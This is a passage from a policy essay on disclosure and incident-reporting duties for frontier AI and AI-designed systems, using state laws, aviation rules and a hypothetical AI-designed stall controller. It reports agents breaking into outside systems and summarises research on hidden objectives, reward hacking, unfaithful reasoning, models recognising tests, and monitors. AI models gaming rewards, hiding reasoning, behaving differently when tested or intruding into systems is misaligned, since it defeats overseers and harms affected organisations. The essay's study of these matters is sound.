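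The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, may also have required a report, as it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI knew of the Medicare breach by the end of August, so that deadline would have passed by 5 September. But it is unclear whether the breach was serious enough or whether the code covers an incident in Australia, and the report would again have gone to a regulator, the AI Office in Brussels. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* also argues that "property" in the act's rules on serious incidents appears to mean physical objects, so a purely digital intrusion may not count as harm to property. The Commission has tried to cover cybersecurity through its guidelines on general-purpose models.

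Agents make so many mistakes that a state office could miss important incidents if it received a report of every wrongly opened file. A high reporting threshold reduces that risk, but it can also exclude incidents that cause no casualties yet contain an important warning. Nobody was hurt at Davis-Besse in 1977, for example, so a duty to report only deaths and injuries would not have covered it. The nuclear rules avoid this problem by listing events that are easy to recognise, such as an unplanned shutdown, whether or not they cause harm. An equivalent rule for AI might cover any case in which an agent enters an outside system without permission. That rule would have covered the Medicare files, and a company could apply it without estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

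The delay was not unusual for that summer. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, at least 90 days after the earliest of those incidents, in April. The attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out from 11 to 13 July, became public much faster. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI established only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but the quickest disclosure came from a victim that had noticed the attack. In the other two cases, most of the delay came before the developer found out, and a law whose reporting deadline runs from that discovery does not shorten it.

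### The first year in practice

Outsiders have little evidence of how SB 53 is working. *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, from the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), describes a portal where developers and the public can confidentially submit reports. These reports are exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES must publish anonymised totals every year, beginning in January 2027, and New York's first report is due a year later. Until California publishes its first totals, outsiders cannot tell whether developers there have reported no incidents or dozens. Even the totals may not help much, because so few companies train models this large that a meaningful description of an incident could identify the company.

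Singer and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning behind SB 53 in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Legislators who act too early may entrench a bad approach, but waiting too long may leave people unprotected. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later policy. It relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and it gives public bodies a role in verifying the companies' claims.

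The report says that much depends on decisions California is still making, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials sort the incident information they receive. It also says the state will need to improve its ability to carry out evaluations and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The Medicare case supports that last concern. The report cites models gaining access to outside databases as part of its evidence that risks have become real, but the definition of a critical safety incident can leave such an event out of the official record.

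One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. All three organisations have a stake in the law, so readers have reason to check the recommendations against the statute, though the main recommendation, for better verification, would make more work for the companies.

The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, also supports disclosure. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The pace of change is a stronger argument against detailed technical requirements, which could be obsolete within a year, than for the reporting threshold. A duty to report unauthorised access to other people's computers would not become outdated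 when a new model appeared.

The states have begun to address verification. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the Illinois audits as a step beyond relying on documents that developers write themselves. In New York, a new centre at Binghamton University will independently evaluate advanced systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The centre has $55 million in donations and capital funding.

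### Proposals for wider disclosure

On 18 November 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, published recommendations that would change the law considerably. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state would set baseline standards itself, require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and widen incident reporting. It could also order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. A developer could then no longer lower its own threshold below the state's minimum before a release. The recommendations are not law, but Newsom has already signed bills that set up a framework for independent verification organisations and a register of AI auditors. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, is also considering emergency shutdown mechanisms, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes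 en 72 horas* (2026).

Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, reported on 24 September that US senators Chris Coons and Brian Schatz, both Democrats, and Katie Britt and James Lankford, both Republicans, were presenting a bill that would impose disclosure duties on certain AI companies. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, would enforce them. Companies would benefit from a single federal standard, particularly once the three states' deadlines overlap in 2027.

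The bill could reduce disclosure if it set a weak federal standard and overrode the state laws, but it could add to disclosure if it left them in force. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and it lets a developer follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead if California finds that rule at least as strict. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes growing agreement among legislators on published safety frameworks, but also active federal opposition to state regulation of frontier AI. When Newsom announced his recommendations in November, he complained that the federal government was still leaving AI companies to police themselves.

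A more specific proposal, published in October 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reports that the framework would give the federal government a closer view of this work while a task force under Jay Clayton shapes the government's relationship with developers. The framework has no legal force unless legislators adopt it. California's November recommendations cover similar ground but would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

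Existing law partly covers the use of AI to develop AI. SB 53 requires developers' frameworks to address the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model will get around human oversight. A developer might also discuss AI-run research in its quarterly summaries, but those are confidential and concern catastrophic risk. Developers do not have to say in the public transparency report what part AI played in making the model.

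Suppose a company uses an older model to write half the training code for a new one and to grade two million practice answers. The older model tends to give high grades to confident answers even when they are wrong, so the new model learns to sound confident. The company's transparency report can comply with SB 53 without mentioning the older model, so a hospital that notices the overconfidence may find nothing in the report that points to the cause. With the disclosure that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes, an investigator would at least know to examine the grades.

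Companies have grounds to resist such a provenance disclosure. Training methods are valuable trade secrets, and a rule would have to distinguish an engineer who accepts an AI system's suggestion for one line of code from a system that runs the whole experiment. Otherwise, every developer could truthfully answer that it uses AI throughout, which would be of little use. A workable rule would have to require developers to report which tasks AI systems performed, which decisions people reviewed, and what records of the work remain.

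## Whether the duties can apply when no human wrote the design rationale

Most of the duties described so far could apply to an AI-designed system without changes to their wording, because they cover what a system does and how it fails, whatever the reasons for its design. Provisions cause trouble when they require reasons for the design, which may not exist, or cover only what the developer knows, which may be very little. The table compares the cases by who must tell whom, what they must tell and when, the kind of information involved, and what enforces the duty.

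| Case | Who tells | Whom | What | Kind of information | When | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear defects (Part 21) | Senior officers of plant owners, builders and suppliers | NRC | Defects that could create a substantial safety hazard | Failure modes | Promptly, once information reasonably indicates a defect | Civil penalties |
| Nuclear events (50.72 and 50.73) | Utility | NRC, and through it the public | The event, its causes and the crew's actions | Incidents | Within hours, then within 60 days | Civil penalties |
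| Airliners (section 105) | Applicants for type certificates and their holders | FAA | Five categories of safety critical information | Behaviour, failure modes and safety analysis | During certification, then on discovery | Up to $1 million per violation; refusal of the certificate |
| Car emissions | Carmaker | EPA | Every device that alters the emission controls, with reasons | Behaviour and rationale | In the application, and when a car in production changes | Penalty per car; refusal of the certificate |
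| ACAS X | Development team | Standards committees and certifiers | The complete logic, the model, the costs and the results | Behaviour, test results, and rationale for the objectives | Throughout development | No separate duty; the FAA led the programme |
| Clinical prediction (HTI-1, until 28 December 2026) | Developer of certified record software | Hospital staff | 31 source attributes | Provenance, behaviour and test results | With the tool, then kept current | Loss of certification |
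| EU high-risk AI (from December 2027) | Developer | Authorities, with shorter instructions for operators | Technical documentation | Behaviour, test results, provenance and rationale | Before sale or use | Fines |
| EU general-purpose AI | Developer | AI Office and downstream companies | Model documentation | Provenance, test results and rationale | On request | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
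| US state frontier laws | Frontier developers | The public and state offices | Safety frameworks, model reports and incidents | Process, test results and incidents | At release; 15 days or 72 hours after learning of an incident | Civil penalties |

Only the emission rules and the EU AI Act require reasons for design choices, and under the emission rules a regulator might not need the original reasons. A carmaker that claims its software prevents engine damage can show this by running the engine without the software. The result would justify the software even if an AI system had written it for some other reason. Annex IV of the AI Act is harder to satisfy with a later experiment, because it also requires the assumptions behind design choices, and an experiment can't show what anyone assumed.

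### Learned behaviour, recorded design and unrecorded design

When no human wrote the design rationale, the amount of evidence left depends on what people did instead. People designed the processes that produced the behaviour of ACAS X and Epic's sepsis model, so they could explain those processes even though they had no separate reason for each output.

An AI system can also design the development process, including choosing the data, writing the training code and deciding which of a thousand trial versions to keep. If it leaves a full record of its instructions, experiments and results, an investigator can see what it tried and rejected, which may be more than human engineers would have recorded. If the record is missing or misleading, the investigator can rely only on the finished system and people's memories of what they asked for.

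Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published figures in September 2026 on how much of its research and development Claude performs. The figures use a scale from the research institute Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI working without people). At AL4, Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of the work by August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI at least collaborates with people, and none was at AL5.

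AI systems already do part of the design work at one leading company, under human direction. The figures are less precise than they look. Anthropic derived them from Slack messages and other work records, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* lists among the difficulties the lack of a standard method and the use of AI to evaluate AI-generated work. The 26% is also a share of tasks, not of design decisions, so it could include many of the choices that shape a model's behaviour or almost none.

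People read few of the records of this work. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A monitoring program reviews their transcripts afterwards and flags one or two in every thousand, or about 100,000 a week. After a further automated review, about 50 a week reach a person. These figures imply 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so people see about one in every one to two million through this channel. Engineers also review code in their ordinary work, but The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck.

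No laboratory has reported that an AI system designed a model's whole training process without people. A milder version of the missing record is probably common already, where the log exists but nobody has checked whether its explanations are true.

### A stall-protection controller designed by an AI system

In a hypothetical example, a manufacturer wants to equip a new airliner with a controller that prevents stalls by lowering the nose without a command from the pilots. Its engineers give the task to an AI system, which writes a simulator, tries 12,000 designs and delivers a small neural network. The network's twelve inputs include the readings of two angle-of-attack sensors and the electric current in the heater that keeps each sensor free of ice. The network can move the elevator by up to 3 degrees.

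In the simulator, the two sensors disagreed only when ice had jammed one of them. An iced sensor is colder, so its heater draws more current, and the network learned to follow the sensor whose heater draws less. The engineers don't know this. When they put ice on one sensor, the controller correctly follows the other. When they cut the power to one heater, nothing happens, because the sensors still agree. When they jam a dry sensor and leave its heater working, the currents are equal and the controller barely moves the elevator.

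Two years later, a bird bends one sensor and cuts its heater wire. The bent sensor shows a dangerously high angle. Its heater draws no current, so the controller follows that sensor and pushes the nose down.

Before the accident, the manufacturer would have filled in the five categories of section 105 roughly like this:

| Category | What tests and measurements can supply | What only a rationale could supply | What stays blank |
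|---|---|---|---|
| Details, functions and failure modes of systems that act without the crew | The twelve inputs, the 3-degree limit and the response to each fault the engineers tried | Why the controller reads the heater currents | The response to combinations of faults nobody tried |
| Autopilot and autothrottle, with the signals that show their mode | Which signal the crew sees when the controller overrides the autopilot | Why the controller waits four seconds before handing back control | Whether it behaves differently in ice, which would amount to a mode without a signal |
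| Failures that the developer anticipates or has concluded would be hazardous or catastrophic | The effect of both sensors reading too high at once | Dangers the AI system found while rejecting other designs | The bird strike |
| Handling qualities that break the rules without software | Everything, if test pilots fly with the controller switched off | Nothing | Nothing |
| System safety assessment | Failure rates of the sensors, wiring and computers | The assumption that a low heater current means an ice-free sensor | The probability of accidents that follow from the assumption |

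The manufacturer could submit all this in good faith and comply with section 105. It does not anticipate the bird strike, so it has nothing to list under the third category. In its proposed rule, the FAA interprets "all design and operational details" as those relevant to a system's function, failure or operational suitability, which would include the heater inputs. An alert FAA engineer might ask why a stall controller uses heater inputs, and the manufacturer could answer only that designs with those inputs scored higher.

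The safety assessment could also make the problem look negligible. Suppose a sensor jams once in 100,000 flight hours and a heater fails equally often. If the two faults are independent, the chance of both in the same hour is

$$10^{-5} \times 10^{-5} = 10^{-10}$$

which is ten times better than the limit for a catastrophic failure. But one bird can cause both faults. If that happens once in ten million hours, the true figure is $10^{-7}$, a hundred times worse than the limit. An engineer who read that a low current means an ice-free sensor would have good reason to ask about a broken heater.

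How easily the manufacturer could supply that sentence depends on who designed the controller and what records they kept. If an engineer had chosen the inputs, she could say that she included the heater currents to detect ice. If the AI system had kept a log, it might show that adding the currents cut wrong choices of sensor from 3% to 0.1%, and that all the improvement came in icing tests. Without an engineer or a log, the manufacturer would have only the list of inputs from which to infer why the currents were included.

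### Who knows a feature that only the designing AI has represented

Suppose the AI system had worked out the link between current and ice and used it to choose the inputs, but no person had noticed. The system represented the link, meaning that its internal numbers carried the information. Whether the manufacturer "knows" about the link can affect both what it must disclose and whether the FAA can fine it. No court or regulator appears to have settled whether the manufacturer knows in such a case, so the answer here is an inference from the FAA's wording and ordinary American law.

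An AI system belongs to none of the groups whose knowledge counts under the FAA's proposal. One of those groups is the company's "responsible agents", but in law an agent is a person who acts on another's behalf. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it. A fact that exists only inside the designing system therefore probably does not count as known to the manufacturer.

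If the system wrote the fact in a log that nobody opened, the manufacturer probably still lacks actual knowledge. A court that applied constructive knowledge, as California's did in the asbestos case, might hold that the manufacturer should have read the log. Once an engineer asks the system why it chose the heater currents and reads a true answer, the manufacturer has actual knowledge, so it has a legal reason not to ask.

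A legislature could remove that incentive by treating everything in the design records as known to the developer. At the volumes Anthropic reports, this would make companies answerable for millions of pages that no person could read, though a computer could search them. A narrower rule would require the developer to search the records of each safety function and ask the designing system a fixed list of questions before applying for approval. Neither rule would reveal a fact that the system never wrote down and does not report when asked.

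### Evidence on recovering a missing rationale

Researchers have tested whether an outsider can recover such a fact from the finished system. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) planted an objective in a language model by training it to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that grade answers during training, even where those programs are wrong. The training material included invented documents about 52 supposed flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate.

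Four teams that did not know the objective then examined the model. Three found it, using methods that included searching the training data, studying the model's internal activity and eliciting revealing answers from it. The fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not find it. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a certifier would need the training data or the parameters, and section 105 does not expressly require either.

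Automated auditors have done less well on the same model. Bricken and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, report that an AI agent found the objective in 13% of its attempts, or 42% when another agent pooled findings from many attempts. *AuditBench* (2026) widened the test to 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour. Its auditing agent succeeded more often with models trained on documents describing the behaviour than with those trained on examples of it. This is discouraging for anyone auditing the stall controller, which learned its rule about heaters from examples that did not describe the rule.

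In these experiments, somebody also knew the answer and could tell the auditors whether they had found it. An auditor of a real system who finds nothing cannot know whether nothing is hidden or the search was poor.

#### Stated reasons

Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which an investigator could read, but this reasoning can omit what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same question with and without a hint at an answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. In a further experiment, models learned to exploit errors in the scoring of their answers. They did so in more than 99% of cases, but in most test settings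 their reasoning mentioned it in fewer than 2%.

Stated reasoning can still expose a good deal. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found that a monitor with access to a model's reasoning caught 95% of one kind of cheating on programming tasks, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only the model's actions. But when the researchers penalised the model for reasoning about cheating, it often kept cheating without writing about it. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (The Indian Express) reports that OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for training its most advanced models accordingly advise against letting automated graders see the reasoning.

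Developers have since replaced the models in those studies. Newer evidence concerns monitorability, which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines as how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reports that in early September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The acknowledgement is more credible because a company has little to gain from making it, but it does not establish how large the decline was.

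The decline may continue. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that three safety researchers had warned inside OpenAI about new designs that could make models more capable but harder to understand. OpenAI fired them in the autumn of 2026, saying they had mishandled sensitive information, which they dispute. The company still agreed with them that preserving monitorability needs a commitment from the whole industry, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It later proposed that a first safety check shared by all laboratories should cover monitorability. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary from ai-today.org, notes that the proposal leaves the passing score undecided.

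#### Models that recognise a test

Test results are also weaker evidence if a model can tell it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, distinguished the two kinds with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

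In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for example by hiding information from its user. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also recognised tests more often, and the researchers found that a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Some of the improvement might therefore not carry over to ordinary use.

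OpenAI's guidelines now recommend that developers track this recognition and set a level at which it blocks further progress. Ordinary use can also reveal what tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use exposed new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment evaluations had not captured.

The stall controller is too simple to recognise a test as a language model might, but the AI system that designed it could. If that system has information about which acceptance tests the engineers will run, it can favour designs that suit those tests, much as Volkswagen's engineers did with their emission software, even if no person intended this.

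### Asking only for behaviour, or requiring a search

Some would conclude that the law should give up on reasons and require a good description of behaviour. This works for the handling category of section 105, which test pilots can complete by switching the controller off, and for the symptom-based procedures in reactors. The difficulty comes with claims about very rare failures. If a system fails with probability $p$ in each hour, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ hours is

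$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

For 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $p$, this chance must be no more than 0.05, so $n$ must be about $3/p$. To support a limit of one failure in a billion hours, the manufacturer would need about three billion failure-free hours. A simulator can supply them, as EUROCONTROL's did for ACAS X. But the controller's simulator does not model a bird cutting a heater wire, so running it for longer would not test that case. A behaviour disclosure cannot by itself support a claim of one failure in a billion hours, but it is enough when testers can cover the relevant conditions or when something else will catch a failure.

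A duty to investigate would go further and replace the knowledge condition, which fails badly when there may be no person who knows. Developers can reasonably object that a duty to find every hidden feature has no end. The law could answer this by specifying the search. For the stall controller, it could require the manufacturer to disturb every pair of inputs together, across the full range of flight conditions. Twelve inputs give

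$$\binom{12}{2} = 66$$

pairs, and one of them is a false sensor reading with no current in the same sensor's heater. The search would have exposed the fault without anyone thinking of birds. Groups of three would add 220 combinations, which a computer could also handle.

Such a duty is also easy to enforce, because an inspector can check whether the developer ran the 66 experiments and does not need to ask what anyone knew. The EPA's list of emission devices has a similar advantage.

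The method does not extend to a language model, whose input can be any text. For such a model, the law could specify how much effort the developer must make, what access investigators get and who chooses the tests. OpenAI's guidelines include a version of this for serious incidents. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that researchers should look for the cause by changing parts of the training or repeating parts of the model's work to see whether the behaviour changes. OpenAI would do this after an incident, whereas a certifier would want at least some of it done before approval.

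### Keeping logs and checking AI-written reasons

Any such law depends on records being kept at the time, because nobody can later recreate the 11,999 designs that the AI system rejected or the scores that decided between them. OpenAI's guidelines recommend keeping agents' transcripts in storage that allows no later changes. This costs little compared with training, and it would help an accident investigator even if nobody had read the transcripts before.

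Experimental results in a log deserve more trust than the AI system's explanations of its choices. An engineer can rerun the experiment showing that heater currents cut errors from 3% to 0.1%, whereas the system's comment that it added the currents "for robustness" is only a claim about its reasons. A disclosure duty should therefore cover the code, data and scores first. It could also require a link from each input and setting to the experiment that led to its selection, which would restore some of the traceability that neural networks lack.

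Developers will object that these records are among their most valuable secrets. Anthropic agreed to give METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access like an employee's, but excluded model architectures because of the risk of leaks. METR has also said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings it could share from an earlier assessment. Secrecy is a good argument against publishing the logs, but a weaker one against keeping them or showing them to a regulator with a duty of confidentiality, as carmakers do in the EU. Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to build AI, and anyone checking those disclosures will also need such records.

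The AI system could write the rationale itself. This would fill in the missing entries in the Annex IV documentation, but the reasons might be invented and sound as plausible as the explanation for the recruitment program's 200-word limit. Human engineers also tidy up their reasons afterwards, so it would be inconsistent to ban only AI-written explanations. It is more useful to ask whether an explanation makes a prediction that somebody can test.

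Suppose the AI system writes that the controller uses heater currents only to detect ice. If that explanation is complete, changing the currents on a hot, dry day should make no difference. An engineer sets one sensor to read 10 degrees too high and cuts its heater current, and the elevator moves. This shows the engineer that the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

The checker has to be independent of the designing system. A second copy of the same model may miss the same errors, so their agreement would prove little. Even a good check shows only that the explanation is right on the points tested, not that it is complete. An AI-written rationale can still be a useful list of hypotheses, but a certifier should give credit only for the parts that have passed a test.

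### Safety cases after Nimrod

A safety case combines these kinds of evidence in one document. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A developer of the stall controller would claim that the controller never endangers the aircraft, divide that claim into smaller ones about sensors, software and pilots, and attach evidence to each. The format suits a system without a human rationale because developers can argue from tests, limits and monitoring, and admit what they can't explain.

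The main objection is that a long document can reassure people without making anything safer. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recent safety case. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), an official inquiry, concluded that escaped fuel had probably touched a hot air pipe and that a competent safety case would have exposed the danger.

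BAE Systems, which prepared most of the case, had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the sign-off without reading BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed from the start that an aircraft with decades of service was safe, so they treated the work as paperwork. He still wanted to keep such documents, but to make them shorter and easier to understand and rename them "risk cases".

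The open hazards should have been a warning, but nobody at the Ministry of Defence had to act on them. Leaving an entry blank when there is no truthful answer is useful only if the person who approves the system has to act on the gap. The FAA could also fail to act if it received the table for the stall controller with the final column filled in truthfully.

OpenAI proposed safety cases for its own work on 28 September 2026, two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Its paper, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The paper calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

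Several of its provisions address what went wrong with Nimrod. A member of another team writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the safety case, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can stop the training run. Auditors get enough access to check the argument, and a newly discovered weakness triggers plans for a pause. In November, OpenAI stated that it had introduced safety cases.

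But the company writes the case, employs the dissenter and decides whether to proceed, and it is under commercial pressure to proceed. The guidelines also cover only the reinforcement learning stage, not deployment, where operators would rely on the model.

Outside assessors could partly make up for this. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a critical blog post by thezvi that quotes the terms. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, will assess four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developer and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a removal weakens its conclusions.

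None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, and the three researchers it fired have complained that the terms make it easy for the company to hide things. A law that relied on safety cases would need to give the assessor a non-negotiable right of access and require the certifier to respond in writing to every open hazard.

### Refusing approval for critical uses

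The strictest response is to refuse approval for any critical function that nobody can explain. This would give developers a strong reason to keep records and build systems that people can understand. But if the AI-designed controller would prevent three more stall accidents than the conventional one over the life of the fleet, refusing it for lack of an explanation would lead to passenger deaths. Doctors relied on trials to prescribe some drugs for decades before anyone understood how they worked.

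The comparison with drugs is less helpful for rare failures. A trial can measure an effect that occurs in one patient in a hundred, but a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year accumulates only three million hours in that time. A year without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below one in a million hours. Showing that it is below one in a billion would take a thousand years without a failure. The estimate that the controller prevents three accidents also comes from the simulator, which does not model the birds.

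A certifier could instead approve the unexplained part inside limits that somebody can explain. An engineer might write a few lines of conventional code that limit the elevator's movement to half a degree whenever the two angle sensors disagree by more than 5 degrees. The bird strike would then cause a small movement that the pilots could easily overcome. But the limit would also weaken the controller when one sensor has iced up, a situation it handled well in the simulator. The manufacturer would have to justify that trade-off to the FAA, and the engineer could explain why she chose half a degree and list the other values she had considered.
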